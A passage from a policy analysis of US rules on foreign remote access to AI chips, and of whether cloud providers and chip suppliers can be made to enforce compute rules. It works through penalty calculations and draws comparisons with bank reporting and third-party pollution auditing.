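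BIS can also conduct end-use checks, which Diaz Trade Law describes as visits to foreign customers to verify that they are who they claim to be and have used the goods as the license or regulations require. If a check fails or remains incomplete, BIS may put the customer on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it more cumbersome. If the host government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS begins proceedings to put the customer on the Entity List, a list of companies to which exporters generally need a license to ship controlled goods. BIS has few officials abroad, which limits how often it can conduct these checks.

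These penalties give foreign companies and governments a reason to admit American officials. To check remote access, though, an official would need to see the customer accounts as well as count the chips. In the Japanese example, an official who only counted the chips would find all 800 where the supplier had sent them.

### Earlier attempts to place the duty

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have given the main duty to cloud providers. According to Stankey, Halm and colleagues, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign users and report certain training of AI models. The proposal was similar to the scheme of Heim and colleagues. BIS had not finalized it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the requirement to report training.

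The proposal would have filled a gap in the November 2026 rule. As National Law Review points out, chips in American data centers have not been exported, so the new rule's text does not cover compute rented from those centers. A Chinese company could thus face a limit on renting chips in Singapore but not on renting the same chips in Virginia.

In October 2024, BIS also extended its Validated End User program to data centers. The program lets preapproved foreign companies receive controlled goods more easily. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS could demand detailed information about an applicant's customers and security. The host country would also have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. Under this program, officials examined the data center themselves before it received the chips, instead of relying on the supplier's checks.

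Three months later, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), which combined approval of data center companies with worldwide licensing. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule divided approved companies into two classes. It limited how "universal" companies could spread their AI computing power around the world and how many chips "national" companies could receive in each country. Both had to meet security and access conditions.

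Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it and abolishes the approval scheme for data centers, though the general Validated End User program survives. Because BIS never enforced the earlier rule, experience can't show whether advance approval on this scale would have worked. A version of advance approval may remain for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a license requirement for that country with an exception for certain preapproved entities, although the rule's own summary mentions only the five countries.

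When BIS withdrew its support for the Diffusion Rule, it warned in a May 2025 policy statement that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That warning was narrower than the present trigger, which applies even without any sign of a military purpose.

The January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 to China made the Chinese buyer responsible for part of the checking. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorized parties from using them remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau are also limited to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS can check the shipment limit against shipment figures, but for the customer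 screening it depends on a company that is subject to Chinese law and would have to turn away its own customers.

### Does BIS have authority over rented compute?

Critics of the November 2026 rule can cite BIS's own earlier advice against it. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider exports nothing because it sends the user no goods, software or technology, and companies built businesses on that advice.

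BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS power to regulate foreign persons' remote access to export-controlled goods, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale noted that BIS's support for it seemed to assume that the agency needed new authority. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

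BIS bases its case on the chips rather than the service. Export law already lets it control what foreign buyers do with American goods, and its regulations cover a "transfer (in-country)", a change within a foreign country. BIS says that switching from a permitted to a prohibited end use counts as such a transfer. A data center that begins serving a restricted company above the trigger would then need a license even though its chips never move. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted from TechCrunch in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

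A 2023 BIS rule restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the rule covers exports to a data center where a restricted company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the compute. BIS invites companies that have broken the rule under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. National Law Review calls the reading retroactive, because the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented compute and many companies in the region believed that renting it out was lawful.

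The Bureau's legal authority seems stronger at the point of sale than afterward. Refusing to let a supplier ship chips for a forbidden purpose is ordinary export control, and that purpose can reasonably include renting the chips to a forbidden user. It is harder to explain why an operator that lawfully owns its chips makes a new transfer by accepting a customer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses are meant to lift. The Bureau's support for the bill is weaker evidence than it looks that the Bureau lacks this authority now, since an agency may want explicit authority even when it thinks it could win in court without it. The bill would also cover remote access to controlled goods in general, not only AI chips in large data centers.

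If a court upheld only the control on shipments, suppliers would still have to question data centers before each sale. But a data center with enough chips could change its customers freely until it next needed to buy from an American supplier. Fast-growing data centers might need to buy again soon, which would give them some reason to be careful about whom they serve. BIS would have much less influence over an operator that had stopped expanding.

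### What two cases show about detection

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The university bought the account through an intermediary company. Reuters learned of the purchase from public procurement documents, not from Amazon.

This was not a proven breach, because BIS advised at the time that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity. The new trigger would probably not cover the purchase either. At $5 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 5,600 chip-hours, enough to use eight H100s for about a month, and the control applies only above 758 of these chips. The purchase is better evidence about what providers can see than about whether they comply. With an intermediary signing the contract, a provider that checked only the signatory might never have learned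 the final user's name.

Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, is a much larger case. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia, its supplier, replied that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no sign that chips had been diverted. By November 2026, the US government had reportedly wanted to put the company on an entity list, according to The Vanguard USA, which cited TechCrunch.

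Nvidia's visits could help establish whether Megaspeed still had the chips, but not who was using them unless the visitors also examined customer accounts and ownership. Under BIS's present reading of the 2023 rule, a data center could have kept every chip and still have received them unlawfully, because a Chinese company used most of the computing power. Nvidia was also inspecting its own customer, and finding diversion would have hurt its business. Its report is some evidence of where the chips were, but BIS would need its own or another independent check before relying on it.

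Two cases cannot show how often suppliers and data centers find evasion. The public doesn't hear about it when a supplier declines a suspicious order, and companies may disclose breaches to BIS in confidence. In both cases, though, the public first learned of the problem from someone other than the company that sold the chips or the computing time. An authority that relies on those companies should also keep other sources, such as procurement records, trade data and informants.

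### Malaysia's plan for disclosure to the state

Malaysia plans to collect some of the missing information itself. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. They would report to the Malaysian government, whereas under the American rule a data center gives most of the information about its customers to its chip supplier, and BIS may see that information only if it asks.

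Malaysia could use import figures to work out how many chips each data center should have, even if the center bought them from several suppliers that can't see each other's sales. Power use would provide a rough check on those figures. If a data center declared 1,000 chips but steadily drew enough power for 5,000, officials would have a good reason to visit. If it drew almost nothing, they might suspect that the chips had gone somewhere else. But neither import figures nor power use would show that a Chinese company was renting the chips.

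Disclosure on these terms would therefore help more against smuggling than against remote access. To apply the American trigger, Malaysian officials would also need customers' names, their ultimate owners and the capacity each rents. The American chain of checks is meant to collect that information, but it has no similar way to compare a foreign data center's total chips with its power use.

Malaysia has its own reasons to track the chips, though American pressure may also be a factor. It is one of the five countries that now face the additional license requirement. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls. The United States is also trying to get foreign governments to help enforce its rules, though it cannot appoint their inspectors or decide what information they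 share.

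## When does a cloud provider have reason to enforce rules against its customers?

The US remote access rule expects data centers to report customers and chip suppliers to question data centers, even though a data center may lose a customer it reports and a supplier may lose a sale by asking too many questions. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on parties who don't mainly commit or benefit from misconduct but might be able to prevent it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Lawyers call such a party a gatekeeper because it can block the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. A cloud provider that refuses to rent out chips for an unreported training run would be a gatekeeper.

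### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability makes sense when four conditions hold: penalties on the wrongdoer alone are too weak to deter the misconduct; gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to step in; they can prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather take its business elsewhere; and the law can induce them to act at a reasonable cost. How well cloud providers meet these conditions depends on the rule and the customer.

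Penalties on the developer may be enough when the developer is large and within the authority's reach. Anthropic, for example, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). A company of that size can pay almost any fine and has a great deal to lose. If it failed to notify the authority of a training run and the authority found out, a fine would probably deter a repeat. Fines work badly against a foreign company with no assets in the country, or a startup that would go bankrupt before it paid. They also work badly for enforcing a cap on training, because a fine doesn't undo a finished model. The case for making providers liable is therefore strongest for caps and for foreign customers.

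Providers have some reasons to act without legal pressure, such as avoiding bad publicity and stricter regulation. But the public gets most of the benefit of a report while the provider bears the cost, and a strict provider may lose business to a lax one. In similar cases, governments have imposed legal duties rather than rely on goodwill. Heim and colleagues point out that laws already require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Providers can accept that duty fairly easily because the customers they report are worth little to them, but a developer that trains models with 10^26 operations is among the most valuable customers a provider can have.

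How reliably providers can stop a breach depends on where else the developer could get compute. Epoch AI, a research organization, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. The example run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would need about 46,000 H100s for 90 days, and few companies could supply them. A duty on every large provider would therefore leave the developer with few alternatives, unless it had enough chips of its own. If the duty covered only some large providers, the developer would go to the others.

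### How large a penalty would have to be

The remaining condition, a reasonable cost, comes down to a comparison. Suppose a provider knows that a customer has broken the rule. If it cares only about money, it will report the customer when:

chance of detection × penalty > profit lost by reporting

Suppose a contract yields $2 billion in profit a year, and there is a 10% chance that the authority later learns that the provider kept quiet. To give the provider a financial reason to report, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.10, or $20 billion.

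Contracts of this size exist. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the ten years from May 2026, or $11 billion a year. Amazon would make about $2 billion a year in profit from that, assuming an 18% margin.

Raising the chance of detection reduces the penalty needed in proportion:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed when $2 billion in profit is at stake |
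|---|---|
| 5% | $40 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |
| 25% | $8 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion |
| 90% | $2.2 billion |

A court or parliament is more likely to accept a $4 billion penalty than a $40 billion one. The smaller penalty requires the authority to discover half of all silent providers, which takes investigators, informants or good data from other sources.

US export law is one guide to the penalties a legislature will allow. The Export Control Reform Act, as Congress passed it in 2018, sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount is trivial here, because at a 10% chance of detection it adds $30,000 to a provider's expected cost of staying silent.

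The alternative of twice the transaction's value could be large enough. If a year of the Amazon contract counted as one transaction, the maximum would be $22 billion, slightly more than the $20 billion needed. In general, if R is the revenue from the contract and m is the profit margin, the provider should report when:

chance of detection × 2R > m × R, that is, when the chance of detection > m ÷ 2

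With an 18% margin, a 9% chance of detection is enough. With a 40% margin, the authority would need 20%.

This result assumes that the government imposes the maximum penalty and that a court counts the whole contract, but a court might count only the unlawful service. In the running example, 38,000 H100s would take 108 days to complete the run, which would cost about $490 million at the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour. The maximum penalty would be twice that, just under $1 billion, or about a twentieth of the penalty needed. The statute also provides for criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The threat of prison may have more effect than the fine because an executive cannot offset a sentence against the company's profits, but prosecutors have to prove that the violation was willful.

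The provider could also have more or less than $2 billion at stake. A developer that missed a notification might pay its fine and continue training with the same provider, especially if every other provider had the same duty to report. If the provider saw only a one-in-four chance of losing the customer, its expected loss would be $500 million, and with a 10% chance of detection the penalty needed would fall to $5 billion. Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google apply "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes. A provider with such a contract might lose very little by halting one suspicious job, if the customer still had to pay. But a provider that expected to lose all ten years of the contract would have $20 billion at stake. With the same chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion, which no government is likely to impose.

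The calculation also assumes that the provider knows about the breach. If the law punishes providers only for failing to report breaches they know about, a provider can protect itself by not looking. To prevent this, the authority would have to penalize providers for skipping required checks as well as for failing to report what the checks found. The American presumption of knowledge partly does this by treating suppliers as having knowledge when their questions go unanswered.

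### The governor's dilemma

Even a well-chosen penalty needs an authority willing to impose it. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020), in *Competence versus control*, call this difficulty the governor's dilemma. The usual theory of delegation treats it as an information problem, in which the agent knows more than the party that appointed it and can use this to avoid control. Abbott and colleagues think power is more fundamental. A competent intermediary can deliver results the governor wants or cause the governor a lot of trouble, and either ability gives the intermediary leverage.

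*The governor's dilemma*, an earlier working paper by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, describes the resulting tradeoff. Tight control limits what the intermediary can learn and do, so the policy may fail, but loose control lets a self-interested intermediary pursue its own aims.

An authority would face this tradeoff when writing instructions for providers. It could prescribe the classifier, its alarm threshold and the contents of every report. Officials could then check compliance easily, but the provider's engineers would have no reason to investigate a job that looked odd to them if the classifier didn't flag it. Or the authority could ask providers to report whatever they considered suspicious. This would use the engineers' judgment, but a provider that reported nothing could say it had seen nothing suspicious.

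Cloud providers have unusually large leverage over an authority that regulates compute, because the authority needs a few very large companies for several purposes at once. Governments also buy cloud services from these companies. In December 2022, for example, the US Department of Defense chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. An authority that suspended one of these companies might interrupt the work of other parts of its own government.

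Closing a provider's data center would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, had the computing power of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That was about 40% of the compute Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using. If an authority closed the campus because Amazon had failed to report some other customer, Anthropic would suffer most, so Amazon's managers could reasonably expect that the authority would never do it. Because chips are concentrated in a few companies, developers can't easily avoid the providers that enforce the rules, and the authority can't easily do without one either.

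Licensing providers would give the authority smaller penalties that it could actually use. A provider might need a license to host any customer with more than, say, 10,000 advanced chips. To hold the license, it would have to keep certain records and make certain checks. For a serious failure, the authority could bar the provider from accepting new customers of that size for six months. Existing customers would keep their service, but the provider would lose sales to its rivals.

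A licensing authority still depends on the companies it licenses. If five companies hold most of the chips, barring one from new business removes a large part of the available capacity, so a government that wants its AI industry to grow may prefer to overlook that company's failure to enforce the rules.

### Providers that own part of their customers

Kraakman's question was about parties who are not the main beneficiaries of misconduct. The largest cloud providers own shares in their biggest AI customers, so they benefit directly when those customers succeed. The Microsoft stake below comes from Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reading of Microsoft's quarterly filing. The other two come from Lichtenberg, who takes them from Anthropic's prospectus.

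| Provider | Developer | Share owned | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% in September 2026 | $10 billion in revenue for Microsoft in one quarter |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% in November 2026 | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% in November 2026 | At least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033 |

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has fallen from the roughly 27% it held after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but its income from OpenAI has grown. The $10 billion was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter, more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Part of that income is a share of OpenAI's sales. TechCrunch puts the share at 20%, though neither company has confirmed this. Anything that slows OpenAI's sales therefore reduces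 Microsoft's income, even if OpenAI keeps renting the same number of chips.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models and keep a fee. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns of conflicts of interest. The chip suppliers that have to question data centers under the US rule have similar ties, since Nvidia and AMD both bought Anthropic shares alongside the public offering.

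A stake can matter far more than the cloud contract. Amazon's was worth about $161 billion at the offering price. Suppose that reporting Anthropic for a breach would lower its share price by 10%, an invented figure. Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its shares, eight times the yearly profit in the worked example. If Amazon stayed silent, it would still suffer that loss whenever the authority discovered the breach, so at a 10% chance of detection only nine-tenths of it counts as a cost of reporting. The penalty needed is then:

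($2 billion + 0.9 × $16.1 billion) ÷ 0.10 ≈ $165 billion

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can use them to order Anthropic to hide or disclose anything, but both still have a financial interest in it. They also sell competing models, so they might not mind seeing Anthropic in trouble with a regulator. However, their stakes in Anthropic are so large that they would probably lose more from a scandal than they would gain in sales.

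One remedy is a separate compliance unit within the provider that decides what to report without approval from the staff who sell computing or manage investments. Its head could answer to both the board and the authority. This would make it harder for a sales manager to suppress a warning about a large customer, but the unit's pay and budget would still come from a company that gains when the customer does well. The authority could also forbid providers to own shares in developers they monitor. However, providers' current holdings are so large that selling them would take years, and providers would still have long supply contracts with those developers.

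Whistleblower rewards give incentives to employees instead of the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. On those terms, if a cloud provider paid a $20 billion penalty, an engineer who had reported the violation could receive at least $2 billion. The authority could set a far lower reward that would still exceed a career's salary.

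Rewards for reporting mainly raise the chance of detection. Suppose 20 employees know about a suppressed warning and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With a 64% chance of detection, the penalty needed in the basic example falls from $20 billion to about $3 billion. With Amazon's stake included, it falls from $165 billion to about $12 billion, because staying silent no longer protects the share price for long.

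The assumption of independence is generous, since colleagues share a culture and often hold the same stock options. A company could also let fewer people see the records. With three employees instead of 20, the chance falls to 14%. Rewards do not help if the provider never ran the checks, because then nobody on its staff knows of the breach.

### When the developer owns the data center

No independent provider exists for roughly half of the compute at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, in the equivalent number of H100s:

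| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

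The three developers that use a parent company's chips account for 3.19 million of the 6.13 million total, or 52%. The estimates are rough, and this in-house share would be about 36% if every figure were at the end of its interval that lowers the share, or 70% if every figure were at the opposite end. The figures also include the compute used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so they do not measure the share of training done in-house. Still, an authority that relied on independent providers would have none to ask about Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI.

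Most of the other half has the opposite weakness, because its providers include the shareholders in the previous table. The main exceptions in Epoch AI's list are Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent chips to OpenAI, and SpaceX, which, like CoreWeave, began renting to Anthropic in 2026. SpaceX also develops its own models through SpaceXAI, so the authority would have to treat its records of that in-house work differently from its records of Anthropic's.

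Heim and colleagues propose treating a company's internal computing division as a provider. This would produce records in a standard form and make a false record a breach in itself, but it would not give the division a reason to report. An outside provider compares a penalty with the profit from one customer, whereas Google's computing division would be reporting Google, which would bear the consequences whether or not the division reported. Kraakman's reason for holding a provider separately liable does not apply here, because the authority can fine the company directly.

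Google's data center managers are less independent of DeepMind than an outside cloud provider would be. Google could require them to report on DeepMind, but both groups work for the same chief executive and shareholders. Splitting the company in two would create an outside provider, but that is a very large intervention for the sake of better records, because it would disrupt an organization that designs its chips, data centers and models together.

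With licensing of data centers, the authority would at least know where the chips were. An owner might need a license for any site with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and would have to declare each large training run there. The license would also let the authority send its own inspectors to the site. For in-house compute, inspection is the only one of these remedies that lets someone from outside the company examine the records.

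Suppose officials inspect a random 30% of large sites each year, and each inspection has an 80% chance of exposing an unreported run. The yearly chance of detection at any large site is then 24%, even if nobody in the company reports the run. The same inspections would help with outside providers. In the example of the $2 billion contract, a 24% chance of detection would lower the required penalty to about $8.3 billion.

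Both percentages are invented, and the 80% is harder to achieve. The officials would have to understand the company's systems well enough to notice missing or altered records, and the authority had hoped to get that expertise from providers. If the officials relied on the company's engineers to explain the data, they would again depend on the people they were checking.

### Small providers and competition

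Heim and colleagues acknowledge that regulators in the United States and Britain were already examining competition among cloud providers and AI companies in 2024. They expect oversight to have a limited effect on competition because their scheme covers only providers with large AI facilities and customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The US rule of November 2026 reaches much smaller businesses. A data center abroad with 759 H100s could exceed the rule's threshold if it rented all of them to restricted companies, so a careful supplier would have to ask about the data center's customers.

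At $2 per chip-hour, close to the rental prices that Epoch AI reports for 2024, such a data center would earn at most about $13 million a year. If a compliance officer, a lawyer and software cost it $1 million a year, that would be more than 7% of its revenue. Microsoft's Azure cloud business earned $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Infobae, or about $1 million every four minutes.

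Exempting small providers would remove this burden but create a loophole. If the duty applied only to providers with at least 5,000 H100s, a developer could rent the 46,000 chips in the running example from ten exempt providers. The loophole is tolerable only as long as training across so many sites remains difficult.

A penalty large enough to discipline the biggest providers could also lead them to drop small customers. Suppose the penalty for failing to report a breach is a fixed $20 billion, the chance of detection is 10%, and a startup brings the provider $10 million in profit a year. If the startup is in breach, keeping it has an expected cost of $2 billion. The provider should therefore drop the startup if it sees more than a 0.5% chance of a breach, since $10 million is 0.5% of $2 billion. It would keep large developers because their profits justify the risk. A penalty set as a multiple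 of the contract's value avoids most of this effect, which is a good reason to prefer that part of the American formula to a fixed sum.

Monitoring could also give providers information about their competitors. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help them compete with it. A provider with enforcement duties would learn more, including when a rival planned its next large training run and how much compute it had set aside. The law could forbid providers from using these records for anything but enforcement, but a leak from a compliance unit to a product team would be hard to prove. Developers could instead encrypt their declarations so that only the authority could read them. The provider could then no longer check the declarations against its own machines' records, and the authority would have to make that comparison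 itself.

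## What happened when other regulators relied on private firms?

Governments have long let private firms do part of the checking in banking, pollution control and aviation. US banks report suspicious customers to the Treasury. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired auditors to measure their pollution, and Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In each case the checker's income came from the firm it checked, as a cloud provider's would.

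### What banks check and report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank has to establish who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns or controls it. The bank builds a profile of the customer's normal business, and its software flags payments that don't fit. Staff investigate each alert. If they find no innocent explanation, they send a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and must not tell the customer about it. The bank also has to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious.

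A compute rule could use either kind of report. It could require providers to investigate unusual jobs and judge which ones to report to the authority, as banks do with suspicious payments. It could also have them report every customer above a certain number of chips, which requires only counting, as banks do with large cash transactions.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the bureau received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million cash reports. About 335,000 banks and other businesses are registered to file. In 2023, banks and similar institutions filed a little over half of the suspicious activity reports, and money transfer firms and similar businesses filed about a third (Brasseur, 2024).

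### How many of the reports lead anywhere

Investigators never open most of the cash reports. From 2014 to 2023, they accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), which summarizes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). That percentage excludes searches that several federal agencies run through their own systems, which accounted for 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches in 2025. GAO still considered the share small after taking those systems into account.

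Part of the trouble is that the $10,000 threshold has not changed since the Treasury set it in 1972. GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. That adjustment would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. A fixed compute threshold would have a similar problem, because more ordinary training runs would cross it each year as developers buy more chips.

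Suspicious activity reports are more useful, though mostly in investigations that began some other way. The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched the bank data in 94% of its cases in 2025. In 88.6% of the cases it opened, the main suspect already appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% of its investigations began with a report. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to the reports, but FinCEN does not say how many FBI cases began with one.

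In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) concludes from such figures that the system doesn't work. He writes for the Cato Institute, which wants to abolish the system. His comparison is unfair because it sets reports of every kind against only the IRS investigations that began with suspicious activity reports. Counting IRS investigations that began with any kind of bank report would raise his estimate from 275 to about 308, and including other agencies' cases would raise it further. His better argument is that if the reports are useful mainly after the police already have a suspect, the police could get the same records from the bank with a warrant, and the bank wouldn't need to report millions of innocent people.

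Other evidence is more favorable to the reports. In a GAO survey of six federal agencies, 59% of staff said they had used the data to start or assist new investigations, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. "Start or assist" is a broad category, though, and there is little better data. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports, so FinCEN knows little about the effect on their cases. A compute authority could avoid this by recording from the beginning what happened to each report a provider sent.

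Anthony's point is more troubling for compute than for banking. Police usually learn of a crime from a victim, an informant or another investigation, and then use the bank's records to investigate it. An unreported training run has no victim to complain, so the authority would need providers' reports to detect it in the first place, which is the purpose bank reports serve least often.

Banking offers a good model for questioning many firms at once. Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, FinCEN can send the names of suspects to financial institutions, which then search their accounts. In 2025, it asked about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per name. With a similar power, a compute authority that suspected the developer in the running example could ask every provider what it had rented and find both halves of the split run.

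Section 314(b) of the same law lets institutions voluntarily share suspicions with one another. More than 7,200 have registered, but only about 65,480 suspicious activity reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. Some banks may share information without saying so in a report. Still, the low figure is a reason to doubt that cloud providers would exchange customer data, as Heim and Egan proposed, unless the law required it.

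### What the checks cost

Banks pay for nearly all of this reporting system. Anthony cites an estimate that US financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance, about 200 times FinCEN's $300 million budget. The estimate comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance software, and covers all work against financial crime, so it is probably too high for the reporting system alone.

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined the accounts of eleven banks, whose direct costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. The costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. If cloud providers face similar fixed costs, small providers will spend a larger share of their operating expenses on compliance than large ones.

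### Why fear of penalties produces too many reports

Takáts (2011), an economist, explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* how penalties can make reports less useful. In his model, a bank watches its customers and tells the government which transactions look suspicious. The government cannot see what the bank saw. It can only punish the bank when an unreported transaction later turns out to be criminal. A bank that thinks only of its own costs will therefore file a report when:

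chance that the transaction is criminal × chance of discovery × penalty > cost of filing

Suppose a report costs $200 to file, an unreported crime has a 10% chance of being discovered, and the penalty for failing to report it is $1 million. The bank should report any transaction with more than a 0.2% chance of being criminal, or one in 500. If the government raises the penalty to $10 million, the bank should report at one in 5,000. The government then receives far more reports and is less able to tell which ones worried the bank. If the penalty is high enough, the bank reports every transaction and has no reason to examine any of them. Takáts recommends lower fines, and a fee for each report to discourage weak ones.

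This advice conflicts with the earlier calculation that a provider may need to face a $20 billion penalty before it will report a customer worth $2 billion a year. The conflict is mild for very large training runs. If only 100 jobs a year are big enough to matter, a provider can send at most 100 reports, however large the penalty, and officials can read them all. But a duty that begins at a few hundred chips, like the US rule on remote access, could cover so many customers that the authority would have the same problem as FinCEN.

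### TD Bank

Although the banking industry as a whole reported heavily, one of its largest members, TD Bank, neglected its checks for years. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to several US agencies. FinCEN's share was $1.3 billion, nearly all the civil penalties it imposed that fiscal year.

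According to prosecutors, TD's automated system failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, about 92% of the bank's total volume. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and one launderer gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards. The main cause was that managers had held the compliance budget flat while the bank's business grew.

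TD saved money by not looking for launderers, and a cloud provider would have the same temptation. TD did not need to protect any particular launderer, since none could have been worth much to a bank of its size. It had already paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious transactions in a large Ponzi scheme, but that penalty did not fix the problem. In 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, went beyond fines and forbade TD's US banks to grow past their existing size. This resembles the penalty suggested earlier for cloud providers, a temporary ban on new large customers, and shows that a government will sometimes use such a penalty against a big company.

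An authority could check whether a cloud provider's records are complete more easily than a bank's, because the number of chips limits how much computing there is to explain. A provider with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours to account for in 90 days. If its records show 150 million used by customers and 30 million idle, 36 million are unaccounted for, which is equivalent to almost 17,000 chips running the whole time. The provider may have a good explanation, such as its own research, but the authority would know to ask for one.

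### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make private auditors honest comes from an experiment in Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, a court ruling had required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. An auditor visited three times a year, took air and water samples, and sent the results to the plant and the board.

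Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and plants shopped for lenient ones despite safeguards that were good on paper. The board had to recertify auditors every two years and could disqualify those who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently did not take all the samples. The board knew the reports were unreliable and made little use of them.

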